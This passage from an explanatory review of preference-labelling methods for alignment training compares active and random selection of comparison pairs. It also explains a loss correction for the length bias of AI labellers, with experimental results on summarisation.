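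Active selection did make training less risky for one weak model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With random pairs, some harmlessness runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With selected pairs, average accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

Both teams favoured large gaps in quality between responses, but Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 different models, while Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single policy. This difference may explain their conflicting results, because selection can help only if some candidates are more useful for training than others. Selection also has more room to improve on random choice when the pool is large and uneven in quality. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*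 (2025), a study of reward models that score each step of a solution, training on 256,000 examples selected from a pool of over a million gave clearly better results than training on 256,000 random ones with labels from the same source.

Random selection is a sensible default when all responses come from the current policy or when labels are cheap. Targeted selection is more promising when experts do the labelling or the pool is large and uneven. In either case, a team should test its method against random selection on a small batch, because some plausible methods do worse.

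### Correcting for the AI's bias during training

Simply mixing a few human labels with many AI labels reduces the AI labeller's bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose people choose the longer response 60% of the time in pairs that differ only in length, but an AI labeller chooses it 80% of the time. With 9,000 AI labels and 1,000 human ones, the longer response wins 78% of the combined labels. The reward model learns to score the longer response 1.27 higher, when the difference should be 0.41. In Banerjee and colleagues' budget experiment, mixtures of human and synthetic data likewise did not outperform the better source alone.

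Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimate the bias and subtract it. The AI labels the human-labelled comparisons too, so that each of these has both kinds of label. The training loss is then

corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss − human loss) on the human-labelled set

In the example, subtracting the 20-point difference from the AI's 80% gives the correct 60%. Prediction-powered inference corrects an average in the same way, but here the loss is corrected at every training step, so the correction can differ between kinds of comparison.

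The AI's errors don't have to be random, and they can be large. What matters is that the human-labelled comparisons reveal the same bias as the rest. That requires several things:

- Both sets must have the same mix of prompts.
- Any response that could appear in the AI-labelled set must have some chance of appearing in the human-labelled set.
- The human labels must reflect the preferences that the team wants to learn.

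If the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses come from different models, the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. For example, if the newer model is twice as likely as the older one to write each response in a pair, that pair counts four times. A pair with a very large weight can dominate the correction, so human labels on old, very different responses are of little use.

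A better AI labeller also reduces the number of human labels needed. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the part due to the human sample depends on the disagreement rate between AI and human labels divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep that part the same.

Xia and colleagues tested the method by deliberately biasing small AI labellers. In the summarisation experiment, a stronger model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the target labels in place of people. The biased labeller favoured longer summaries and agreed with those labels only 63% of the time. The table shows how often each trained policy beat a reference summary, as judged by Haiku and by a GPT model not used in training.

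| Share of target labels | Mixed, Haiku | Corrected, Haiku | Mixed, GPT | Corrected, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – | 77.2% | – |

With 10% target labels, the corrected method did about as well as simple mixing with 30%. On the pool of 14,764 prompts, that is roughly 1,500 labels instead of 4,400. At 5%, the correction gave almost no benefit according to the GPT judge, probably because so few labels made the estimate of the bias too noisy. Even at 30%, the corrected policies performed well below those trained entirely on target labels. Each result comes from one trained policy, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

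The team's other method estimates how often people would prefer the new policy to the old one, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Its basic version was less reliable. The GPT judge preferred its summaries 63.5% of the time with 30% target labels, compared with 68.8% for the corresponding mixed-label method.

These experiments correct the training of a policy, not a separate reward model. The same formula should work for a reward model, because DPO uses the same pairwise logistic loss, with a score calculated from the policy's probabilities. Xia and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't use human labels in the summarisation or dialogue experiments. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports that training with far fewer human labels gave results competitive with fully human-labelled training, and that the gains were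 largest where the synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences.

Active selection can undermine this kind of correction. If people label only the comparisons that the AI probably got wrong, the AI will look much worse than it is, and the correction will overshoot. A team can still use both methods if it estimates the bias from a random sample and keeps that sample separate from the comparisons it chooses for their difficulty. Or it can select each pair with a known probability and give more weight to pairs that were less likely to be selected. Xia and colleagues leave combining active selection with bias correction to future work.
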